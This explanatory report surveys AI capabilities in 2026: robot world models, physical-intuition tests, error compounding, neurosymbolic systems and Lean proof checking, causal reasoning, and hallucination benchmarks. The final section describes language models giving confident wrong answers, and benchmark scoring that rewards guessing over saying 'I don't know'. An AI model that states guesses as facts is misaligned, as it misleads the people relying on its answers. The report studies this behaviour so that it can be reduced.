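Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate pictures and greatly increased the scale. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. They found that the prediction error on new scenes depends on the amount of computing *C* used in training:

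*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(α − γ ln *C*)

*E* is the error that no amount of computing would remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights predicted the errors of the two larger models very accurately.

Skills also appeared in a consistent order in simulation. At around 10²⁰ calculations, models learned to move the arm to a position, and at about three times that, they learned to do so while holding an object. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²², and pushing an object towards a target took about 10²². This supports the view that physical skill comes with scale, even for the design that LeCun prefers. But on the fitted curve, the largest models are already close to *E*, and Zholus and colleagues think further progress will need more varied robot data rather than more weights.

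The researchers used a real robot arm to compare RoboJEPA with two vision-language-action models, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅. Such models turn camera images and an instruction in words into movements, and they learn mostly by imitating demonstrations.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST | words | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | words | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | one picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
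| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | one picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

π₀.₅ can pick an object up and put it somewhere else in half its trials, yet it can't lift one when asked. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" is rare in its training data, which consists mostly of pick-and-place demonstrations. If so, this illustrates LeCun's complaint that such models need training for every situation. A planner that compares predictions with a picture doesn't depend on the wording. However, Zholus and colleagues warn that the table isn't a fair comparison, since the models differed in their training and in the kind of instruction they were given.

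V-JEPA 2-AC was given pictures of the intermediate stages, while RoboJEPA had to work those stages out for itself, so RoboJEPA's 27% isn't a step backwards from V-JEPA 2-AC's 65–80%. The gap probably reflects how much the pictures helped.

Newer designs combine planning with imitation. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a single model both to propose actions and to predict their results, so the planner starts from sensible suggestions instead of random ones. Compared with earlier JEPAs, planning was 32 times as fast, and the success rate rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of contact. On tasks that need long plans, it rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, so more than half of attempts still fail.

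### Tests of physical intuition

Success with a robot arm depends on many things besides understanding physics, so researchers also test that understanding directly. Developmental psychologists show infants possible and impossible events and measure how long the infants look, since they look longer at what they didn't expect. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains how researchers adapt this to AI. They compute a model's "surprise" at each frame of a video, usually from the gap between what it predicted and what happened, and check whether the impossible video scores higher than the possible one.

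*IntPhys 2* (2025) tests understanding of four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through each other. People got nearly everything right, while most of the models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Models released since these mid-2025 results are so much stronger in other ways that the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But the scores show that the models of 2025 could describe videos well without having learned physical principles that most toddlers know.

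Maes and colleagues gave LeWorldModel a simpler version of the test. Its surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to another place, which is encouraging for a model of 15 million weights. Its surprise rose much less when an object suddenly changed color, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They take this to mean that the model is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. But a sudden color change also breaks the rules of the physical world, so the model has learned only some of them.

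### Separate world models or larger language models?

The results with robot arms give some support to both sides. Vision-language-action models extend present models to robots, since most of them start from a network already trained on images and text. One of them, π₀.₅, given only instructions in words, did about twice as well as the largest RoboJEPA at picking up and placing objects, but RoboJEPA did much better at grasping and lifting.

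So a robot can do some useful things without comparing the predicted results of different plans. But π₀.₅'s success doesn't show that it learned any physics from text, because it was also trained on recorded robot demonstrations.

Neither approach was reliable enough in these tests for a factory. Even a robot that succeeded 95% of the time, handling one part a minute, would fail about 24 times in an eight-hour shift, and someone would have to be there to deal with each failure. It is still unclear which approach will become reliable enough first. The comparison by Zholus and colleagues was not a fair test, because the two kinds of model were given different robot data and different forms of instruction.

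The most likely outcome may be a system that combines a world model with other kinds of model. LeWAM combines a planner with a model that imitates, and Zholus and colleagues cite another system, τ₀-VLA, that uses a world model to choose a robot's next subtask. In 2025, Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model and got the best scores for a model of that size on several tests of answering questions about video. According to 蒋, LeCun regards a world model as one part of an intelligent system, so he could be right that one is needed even if it ends up inside a product that people call a language model.

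### Which physical tasks remain hard

Martial Hebert, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said in remarks reported by AsiaOne that picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, which together are much more complex to predict than the next word in a sentence. Clutter makes the task harder because the robot must also predict what its arm will knock over.

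Cloth is even harder to predict because it has no fixed shape. Hafner says robots might fold clothes and put away dishes in the future. When Zholus and colleagues turned RoboJEPA's predictions back into images, only the larger models' images showed the cloth folding. The fold was blurred out in the smaller models' images, so those models couldn't be used to plan one.

Speed matters more in factories than in homes. RoboJEPA takes several seconds to make a plan even with several graphics processors, which is too slow for a moving conveyor belt. A robot in a home can work more slowly, but homes are all different and have no technician standing by.

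If planning with world models became reliable, giving a robot a new job would be easy. A factory worker could photograph one correctly packed box, and the robot would work out how to pack the rest, with no new demonstrations when the product changed. At home, a picture of a laid table might be enough for the robot to lay one. But a picture can't specify everything. A photograph of a clear table doesn't show whether the leftovers belong in the fridge or the bin, and the obvious way to specify that is in words.

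## Following exact rules and reasoning about causes

A robot can work with slightly wrong predictions because it looks again before each move. But payroll, long division and mathematical proof follow exact rules, and one wrong step usually spoils the result.

A neural network trained on examples of a rule can get nearly all of them right without learning the rule. Suppose a network adds two long numbers by working out each digit of the answer from only that digit's column and the two columns to its right. This is usually enough to tell whether there is a carry into the column. If the digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. The carry depends on columns further right only when they add up to exactly 9. With random digits, one column in ten adds up to 9, so two neighboring columns both do about once in a hundred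 times. If the network always gives the digit for no carry in those cases, it gets about half of them wrong.

This network gets about 99.5% of digits right, but it gets about a third of 100-digit sums wrong. Its answer to 99,999 + 1 is 99,000. Random training examples rarely expose the shortcut, so training does little to remove it. A programmer would write the rule for carrying once, and it would work for numbers of any length.

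Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the design of today's networks permits systematic behavior but doesn't guarantee it. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, but a network's design doesn't ensure that it can do both. They conclude that more scale won't help. Part of their evidence is that large networks persistently struggle with ARC puzzles, which is no longer true. They also credit Aizawa with the point that someone could easily write a symbolic program that can produce "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Symbols make it possible to state a fully general rule, but they don't guarantee that a program uses the right one.

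### How small errors add up

In the earlier example, a model that got 99% of steps right had only about a 37% chance of getting through a 100-step solution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) turns this around and asks how long a task a model can finish. If the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing *H* steps is *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* gives

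*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% chance of success, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. This improvement of less than one percentage point would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never fixes a mistake. Real models can fix some mistakes, but they also tend to make more once their context contains earlier ones.

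A popular test of rule-following is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks it takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 8 disks need 255. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that reasoning models solved small versions but failed on larger ones when they had to write out the moves without code. That doesn't prove the models hadn't learned the rule, because a player who gets 99% of moves right will finish the 3-disk puzzle 93% of the time and the 8-disk puzzle 8% of the time.

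In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the psychologist Gary Marcus reports a similar result from February 2026. Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University gave a block version of the puzzle to two vision-language-action models. The better one solved the 3-block version 34% of the time, and neither could solve a 4-block version. A system that combined a neural network with a symbolic planner solved the 3-block version 95% of the time and the 4-block version, which it hadn't seen before, 78% of the time. It also used nearly 100 times less energy.

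Compounding errors explain much of this. If the puzzles took the minimum number of moves, a 34% success rate over 7 moves implies about 86% per move, and at that rate the model would finish 15 moves only 10% of the time. The hybrid's 95% implies over 99% per move, which predicts 90% on the larger puzzle, so it too did worse than compounding alone predicts. The test is also weak evidence about the best language models, since GPT-6 Astra wrote its own maze solver when given a maze.

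### Joining networks to symbolic systems

A symbolic system is software that manipulates explicit symbols by exact rules, like a calculator or a proof checker. Marcus has argued since 2001 that AI needs both networks and symbols, a combination called neurosymbolic AI. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) says that networks learn well but generalize badly, and that symbolic systems do the reverse. For example, the equation *y* = 3*x* + 2 works for every value of *x*, including ones nobody has tried. He also wants explicit structure, so that "horse rides astronaut" reliably differs from "astronaut rides horse". In addition, he wants database-like records that keep facts about an individual separate from facts about its kind. He thinks networks will keep making things up without such records.

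Symbolic systems have also long been disappointing. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements. Cyc now has more than 25 million statements. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling thinks turning common sense into mathematics is almost surely a bad idea, because so many of the rules, such as "people love their children", have exceptions.

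The two can work together in quite different ways:

- **The network calls a tool.** Asked for 27 times 14, a language model writes a line of Python and reads off the result. The arithmetic is then exact, but the model may have written the wrong program. When Marcus and Lenat had GPT-3 translate a question about touching a blue object into Cyc's language, its output looked right at first but implied that the thing touching the object was the date.
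- **The network proposes and a checker decides.** The network can guess freely, because a symbolic program rejects whatever breaks the rules. This needs a task whose rules someone has written down completely.
- **The developer builds rules into the network.** Training works by following slopes, and a rule that is simply true or false has no useful slope. Logic tensor networks, which Scientific American also describes, therefore give statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Take the rule "every daughter is a child". If the network gives "Ana is a daughter" 0.9 and "Ana is a child" 0.6, one common formula scores the rule at 1 − 0.9 + 0.6, or 0.7. Training then adjusts the weights to bring that closer to 1. The result is a strong tendency to obey the rule, which is less than a guarantee.

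A fixed division of labor can also reduce the training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, used a neural network to recognize objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. She told Nature that a neural network alone needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

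### From a statement to an accepted proof

Mathematics has the best-developed example of a network working with a checker. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of the checker, Lean, at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Mathematicians adopted it later. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he uses Lean mainly for Mathlib, its large library of checked mathematics. He also says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers.

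Here is a small theorem in Lean, that the sum of two even numbers is even, with its proof:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m
  omega
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It says that *a* is twice some number, that *b* is twice some number, and that therefore *a* + *b* is too. The last four lines are the proof, and each is a tactic. Polu, Han and Sutskever, who built an early theorem prover at OpenAI, describe tactics as search procedures that turn a high-level instruction into the low-level proof that the system accepts. A search for this proof might go as follows:

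1. Lean reads the statement and displays the goal, which is to find an *n* with *a* + *b* = 2*n*.
2. The network suggests some tactics. One is `use k + m`, which Lean rejects because *k* and *m* don't mean anything yet. Another is `use a`. Lean accepts it, but the goal becomes *a* + *b* = 2*a*, which is false unless *a* and *b* are equal. Nothing the network tries next can finish the proof, so the search goes back.
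3. The network suggests the two `obtain` lines, which give the name *k* to half of *a* and *m* to half of *b*.
4. Now `use k + m` works, and the goal becomes *a* + *b* = 2(*k* + *m*).
5. The tactic `omega`, a standard procedure for this kind of arithmetic, closes the goal.
6. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks the finished low-level proof.

If a checker caught every bad step immediately, errors would hardly compound. A network whose suggestions were right half the time would finish a 100-step proof in about 200 suggestions, whereas without a checker it would almost never finish. But Lean only checks whether a step is legal, so it accepted `use a`, which was useless. With six suggestions at every step, there are about 10²³ possible 30-step proofs, so a good prover also needs a way to estimate which goals are worth pursuing.

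AlphaProof learned this by trial and error. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero, the game-playing program. Together with a geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account. More searching helped much more in number theory than in combinatorics. Going from two minutes to twelve hours of chip time per problem raised AlphaProof's success rate on Olympiad problems from 39% to 61% in number theory, but only from 11% to 13.5% in combinatorics.

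### What a checker added to 722 papers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) says that OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups. The model averaged three hours per result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

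The next day OpenAI withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Lean catches this kind of mistake, because a wrong sign leaves a goal that no tactic can close. By mid-November there were still three withdrawals, out of roughly 400 papers without code. That rate is low, but it only includes errors that somebody has found.

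Lean code doesn't settle the matter either, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem in the paper. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A prover would at least fail to prove this statement. A true statement that is weaker than the real theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept its proof.

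Something like this happened in October, though OpenAI never claimed otherwise. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Reading the statement alone can be a big job. The startup Axiom has announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Running the code can also be hard. When Buzzard tried to run Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

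Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness. Proofs and Prompts argues that believing a result because Lean accepted it is still basically an appeal to authority, and that a mathematician doesn't know the result until she has studied the proof herself. Few people meet that standard for most of the mathematics they use, but it describes well what a checker can't supply. Although Lean greatly reduces how much a person has to read before trusting a theorem, it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

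### Hybrids, or networks that learned to use software?

Marcus regards all this as vindication. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he counts AlphaProof as neurosymbolic, along with any chatbot that runs Python. He also includes Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, because leaked source code showed a 3,167-line component full of hand-written if-then rules. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, agrees with this definition and calls a language model with a code interpreter obviously neurosymbolic.

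Other researchers doubt that the symbolic parts of these systems explain their success. Richard Sutton told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He argues that for 70 years, methods that use more computing to learn and search have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. On this view, AlphaProof succeeded through learning, because nobody wrote down how to find a proof and the network learned to use Lean as an external tool.

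The disagreement is partly about words. If every network that uses ordinary software is a hybrid, nearly every AI product is one, and the label no longer predicts much. It seems more useful to ask which part had to improve. Lean, the proof checker, existed for more than a decade without proving any famous conjectures, and the networks changed far more than Lean did before the proofs of late 2026, which favors Sutton's view. But Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the proof relied on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people built up over years. AI now writes such libraries too, including Tau Ceti, which contains Axiom's theorem.

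Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much Lean contributed to the October results. Marcus (2026) complains in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company didn't disclose whether the model wrote its proofs in one go or revised them with Lean's help. More than half of the papers have no Lean code, so the model can evidently write a proof without producing a formal version. It may still have learned to write proofs by training with a proof checker.

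Marcus doubts that the method will carry over to fields such as medicine, and quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone work out a corporate tax return. But the method seems more promising for tax than that remark suggests, because much of a tax code consists of exact rules, which a government could publish in a form that software can check. An AI could then fill in a return and have a checker reject any line that broke a rule, though somebody would still have to decide matters such as whether a dinner was a business expense.

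### Pearl's three levels

Marcus was once equally firm about causes. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he quotes the journalist Karen Hao's summary of his 2019 position that networks deal only in correlations and would never understand causal relationships, however much data they had. Kahneman also had causality on his list.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl spoke at the same 2020 debate as Kahneman. In his talk, *The Domestication of Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2020), he proposed that a system has "deep understanding" if it can answer questions at three levels:

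- **Association**: what should I expect if I see *x*? The notation is *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among cases where *x* happens to be true.
- **Intervention**: what will happen if I do *x*? This is *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of *y* if someone makes *x* true.
- **Counterfactual**: what would have happened if I had acted differently? This is *P*(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that *x* would have led to *y*, given that in fact *x*′ and *y*′ occurred.

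An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. A school offers tutoring before an exam, mostly to students who are struggling.

| Students | Passed with tutoring | Passed without tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling (100) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Others (100) | 19 of 20 (95%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| All (200) | 59 of 100 (59%) | 74 of 100 (74%) |

Suppose the school's records contain only the bottom row. Then *P*(pass | tutoring) is 59% and *P*(pass | no tutoring) is 74%, so tutoring looks harmful even though it helps both groups. Struggling is a hidden common cause, because it makes a student more likely both to get tutoring and to fail.

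To find the effect of an intervention, we have to weight the two groups by their share of all students instead of their share of the tutored ones. If *z* stands for the group, and nothing else affects both tutoring and results, then

*P*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *z*) × *P*(*z*)

If everyone were tutored, the pass rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 72.5%. If no one were tutored, it would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5, or 57.5%. Tutoring therefore raises the pass rate by 15 points, even though the pass rate in the records is 15 points lower for tutored students than for untutored ones.

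More records of the same kind wouldn't help. A school where tutoring is harmful and assigned at random could produce exactly the same bottom row. To tell the two schools apart, someone has to record which students were struggling, or choose the tutored students by tossing a coin.

Counterfactual questions are harder still, such as whether Ana, who failed without tutoring along with 25 other students, would have passed with it. Tutoring would have raised the expected number of passes among the untutored from 74 to 86, so at least 12 of the 26 who failed would have passed. As many as 22 could have passed if tutoring would also have made some of the 74 fail. Ana's chance of passing with tutoring is therefore between 46% and 85%. Even a perfect experiment can't narrow that range by itself, because nobody sits the same exam both with and without tutoring.

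### What reading can teach about causes

A language model can learn about causes by predicting text, because the text describes causes as well as correlations. People write that schools give tutoring to students who are struggling, and they publish the results of experiments. Pearl wanted to supplement data with domain knowledge and common sense, and a language model gets a good deal of both from its training text.

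In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one caused the other. It was right 97% of the time, 13 percentage points more than the best statistical method, which used only numerical data. The test pairs were already public, so the model may have remembered some answers. Recalling known causes is useful, but it isn't the same as working out unfamiliar ones.

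CLadder, a 2023 test by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, is closer to the tutoring table. It has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions across all three of Pearl's levels, each with the probabilities needed to answer it. GPT-4 got 62% right, and 70% when the prompt took it through the steps of a causal analysis. Guessing would get about half right. These scores are three years old and come from a model without today's training in reasoning. A model that can do research mathematics should be able to do the calculation easily. Noticing that the school's records are missing a column is probably harder, because the numbers don't show that anything is missing.

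A model can also learn how to experiment by reading. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents only on recordings of an expert that ran experiments and then used the results. In a new situation, the agents ran their own experiments and discovered causal links that never appeared in the recordings. GPT-6 Astra similarly learned unfamiliar games by pressing keys to see what happened. Choosing which key to press is an intervention, so Astra was no longer limited to association. Experimenting was easy in these games because trying an action did no harm.

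An AI that was good at reasoning about causes would make some everyday questions much easier to answer. A retailer whose sales had dropped after a price rise and a new website could ask which caused the drop, and the AI could suggest restoring the old website for a random half of customers. But it couldn't learn a result by reading if nobody had written it down. A model that has read every trial of older painkillers may have good reason to suspect that a new one harms the liver, but someone still has to give the drug to patients and test their blood.

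## Recognising when an answer may be wrong

An AI that can't answer a question can still be useful if it says so and passes the question to someone who can. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Kahneman and Fridman discussed cars that share the driving with a person. Kahneman said that if only people could solve some problems, the machine would have to recognise that it was in a "problematic situation" and call the human. He thought this must be very difficult to program without understanding the problem. Fridman added that to recognise every such situation, a machine would almost have to be smart enough to solve all the problems itself.

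Factual questions are a simple case of this, because a language model often gives a wrong answer when it could have said "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call a plausible falsehood stated with too much confidence a hallucination. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

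Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

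### Why models guess

Pretraining causes some hallucinations even if every statement in the data is true. A network can learn grammar from patterns, but a person's name doesn't predict his birthday, so the model can only know the date if it has read it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often the model hasn't read such a fact, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact won't have appeared in it at all. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that has had only pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It gives a date even when it doesn't know the right one because it has learned to write like its training data, in which people mostly state birthdays rather than say they don't know them.

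Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. Suppose a sentence has two possible next words, and the first is correct 70% of the time. A model that gives the first word a probability of 0.9 has an average error of about 0.76, by the logarithmic formula that pretraining uses. Lowering the probability to 0.7 reduces the error to 0.61, the lowest possible. In OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

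Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer scores 1 point and everything else scores 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. Training a model to score well on such tests therefore trains it to guess.

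They propose that each test state a confidence target, *t*, in its instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 60% confident should therefore not answer, because its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, but at 80% confidence the expected score rises to +0.2 and it should answer.

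The rule relies on calibration. If a model's stated confidence is 80% but its accuracy is only 60%, it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* shows how much the scoring matters by comparing two of the company's 2025 models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. A model that never answered would score 0, which is higher than both.

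### How often the models of late 2026 guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. The questions come from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, explain that the models can't look anything up, and that the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another language model then sorts the responses. The hallucination rate is

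incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

So it measures how often a model guessed when it could not answer a question correctly, not the chance that a given answer is wrong.

The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, in October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Two Google models had far lower rates at high effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

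A model with a high hallucination rate can still be the best choice. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable gets about 12% wrong. Of every 100 questions, it fails to answer 21 correctly and gives wrong answers to about 12 of those, which is a hallucination rate of about 57%.

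The table scores these results using the penalties that Kalai and colleagues suggest. The numbers are per 100 questions, and some are approximate because they are calculated from the published rates and net scores.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 | If it costs 3 | If it costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 67 | 43 | −29 |
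| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 4.6 | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17.3 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2.1 | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable is clearly best when the penalty for an error is small. With a penalty of 3, Fable, Carbon and Argon are about level. With a penalty of 9, Argon is best, and both Claude models do worse than a model that never answers. However, the instructions didn't mention any penalty, and the Claude models might have guessed less if they had been told it was 9.

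### What the differences imply

As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, these models have broadly similar designs, so something else must explain most of the gap between 4% and 59%. The rate can differ even between settings of the same model, as with Carbon, where it is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort. Perhaps longer reasoning turned up more answers that seemed good enough to give. Reasoning doesn't always have this effect, since OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the company's first reasoning models declined to answer more often than GPT-4o did.

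Developers have also lowered the hallucination rate over time. On an earlier version of the test, Jackson and colleagues measured 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Argon's rate on that version was 15%, a clear change for Google. When the test was new, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model led mainly because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high.

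A model doesn't have to be powerful to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. Jackson and colleagues also found in 2025 that general ability didn't reliably predict a low rate. For questions of fact, these results count against Fridman's idea that a machine must nearly be able to solve a problem to recognize that it can't.

But a model could get a rate of 0% by never answering, so a low rate doesn't prove that it can identify the questions it would get wrong. Argon's results are better evidence. If Opus 5.5 declined questions at random until it gave only about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, its right answers would fall in the same proportion, from 65 to about 8. Argon gives about 2 wrong answers and still gets 48 right, so it must be declining mostly the questions it would get wrong.

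Argon's caution may reduce the number of questions it gets right, since some of the guesses it no longer makes would presumably have been correct. Artificial Analysis reports that Argon got 50% right on the earlier version of the test, 5 points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

### Changing the rewards

The most direct remedy is to use the scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model tries the same question eight times and gives one right answer, five wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the average is 0.125. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both fall below it, so training makes both less likely. If a wrong answer scores −3 instead, the average is −1.75. The right answer is now 2.75 above the average and "I don't know" is 1.75 above it, while a wrong answer is 1.25 below, so training makes "I don't know"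 more likely. The same calculation works for any question with a known answer, but not for work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

OpenAI's two small models and Google's recent ones show that a developer can greatly reduce guessing, but not how much of the reduction came from changed rewards, because each new model differs from the last in many other ways. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model with different penalties and change nothing else.

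Tests have started to reward caution as well. In the main index of Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of a model's score and avoiding hallucination for 5%. This gives developers some reason to reduce guessing, but the formula can also lower a model's score when it gets more answers right. If Fable correctly answered one of the questions it now declines, it would get 80 right instead of 79, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). The gain in accuracy would add 0.1 points to the index and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.14, so its score would fall. A score that subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer wouldn't have this problem.

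### Measuring confidence

Other remedies try to measure how likely an answer is to be wrong, and other software can then decide whether to show it.

A model's internal activity can help predict whether its answer is right. Researchers record this activity while the model answers thousands of questions with known answers, then train a small classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026) describes a circuit Anthropic studied in one of its models. The circuit produces "I don't know" by default, but another signal switches it off when the model reads a familiar name. This can happen even when the model lacks the fact it needs, and the model then makes something up. In this case, the model hallucinated because its existing check for missing knowledge was faulty.

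Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai would have shown that its answers were unreliable. A program can measure the disagreement by grouping the answers by meaning and calculating the entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers that all agree have an entropy of 0. If eight agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, it is about 0.64, and if all ten differ, it is about 2.3.

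In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford tested both methods on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and checked how often each method gave the wrong answer the higher uncertainty. Entropy over meanings did so about 79% of the time on average, and a classifier trained on internal activity about 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were much weaker than today's, but the results suggest that both methods help and that neither is reliable enough to use alone.

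Asking a model the same question repeatedly also can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always said 2 or 3, when the right answer is 1. A related reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, used a better method, spelling out the word, and got it right.

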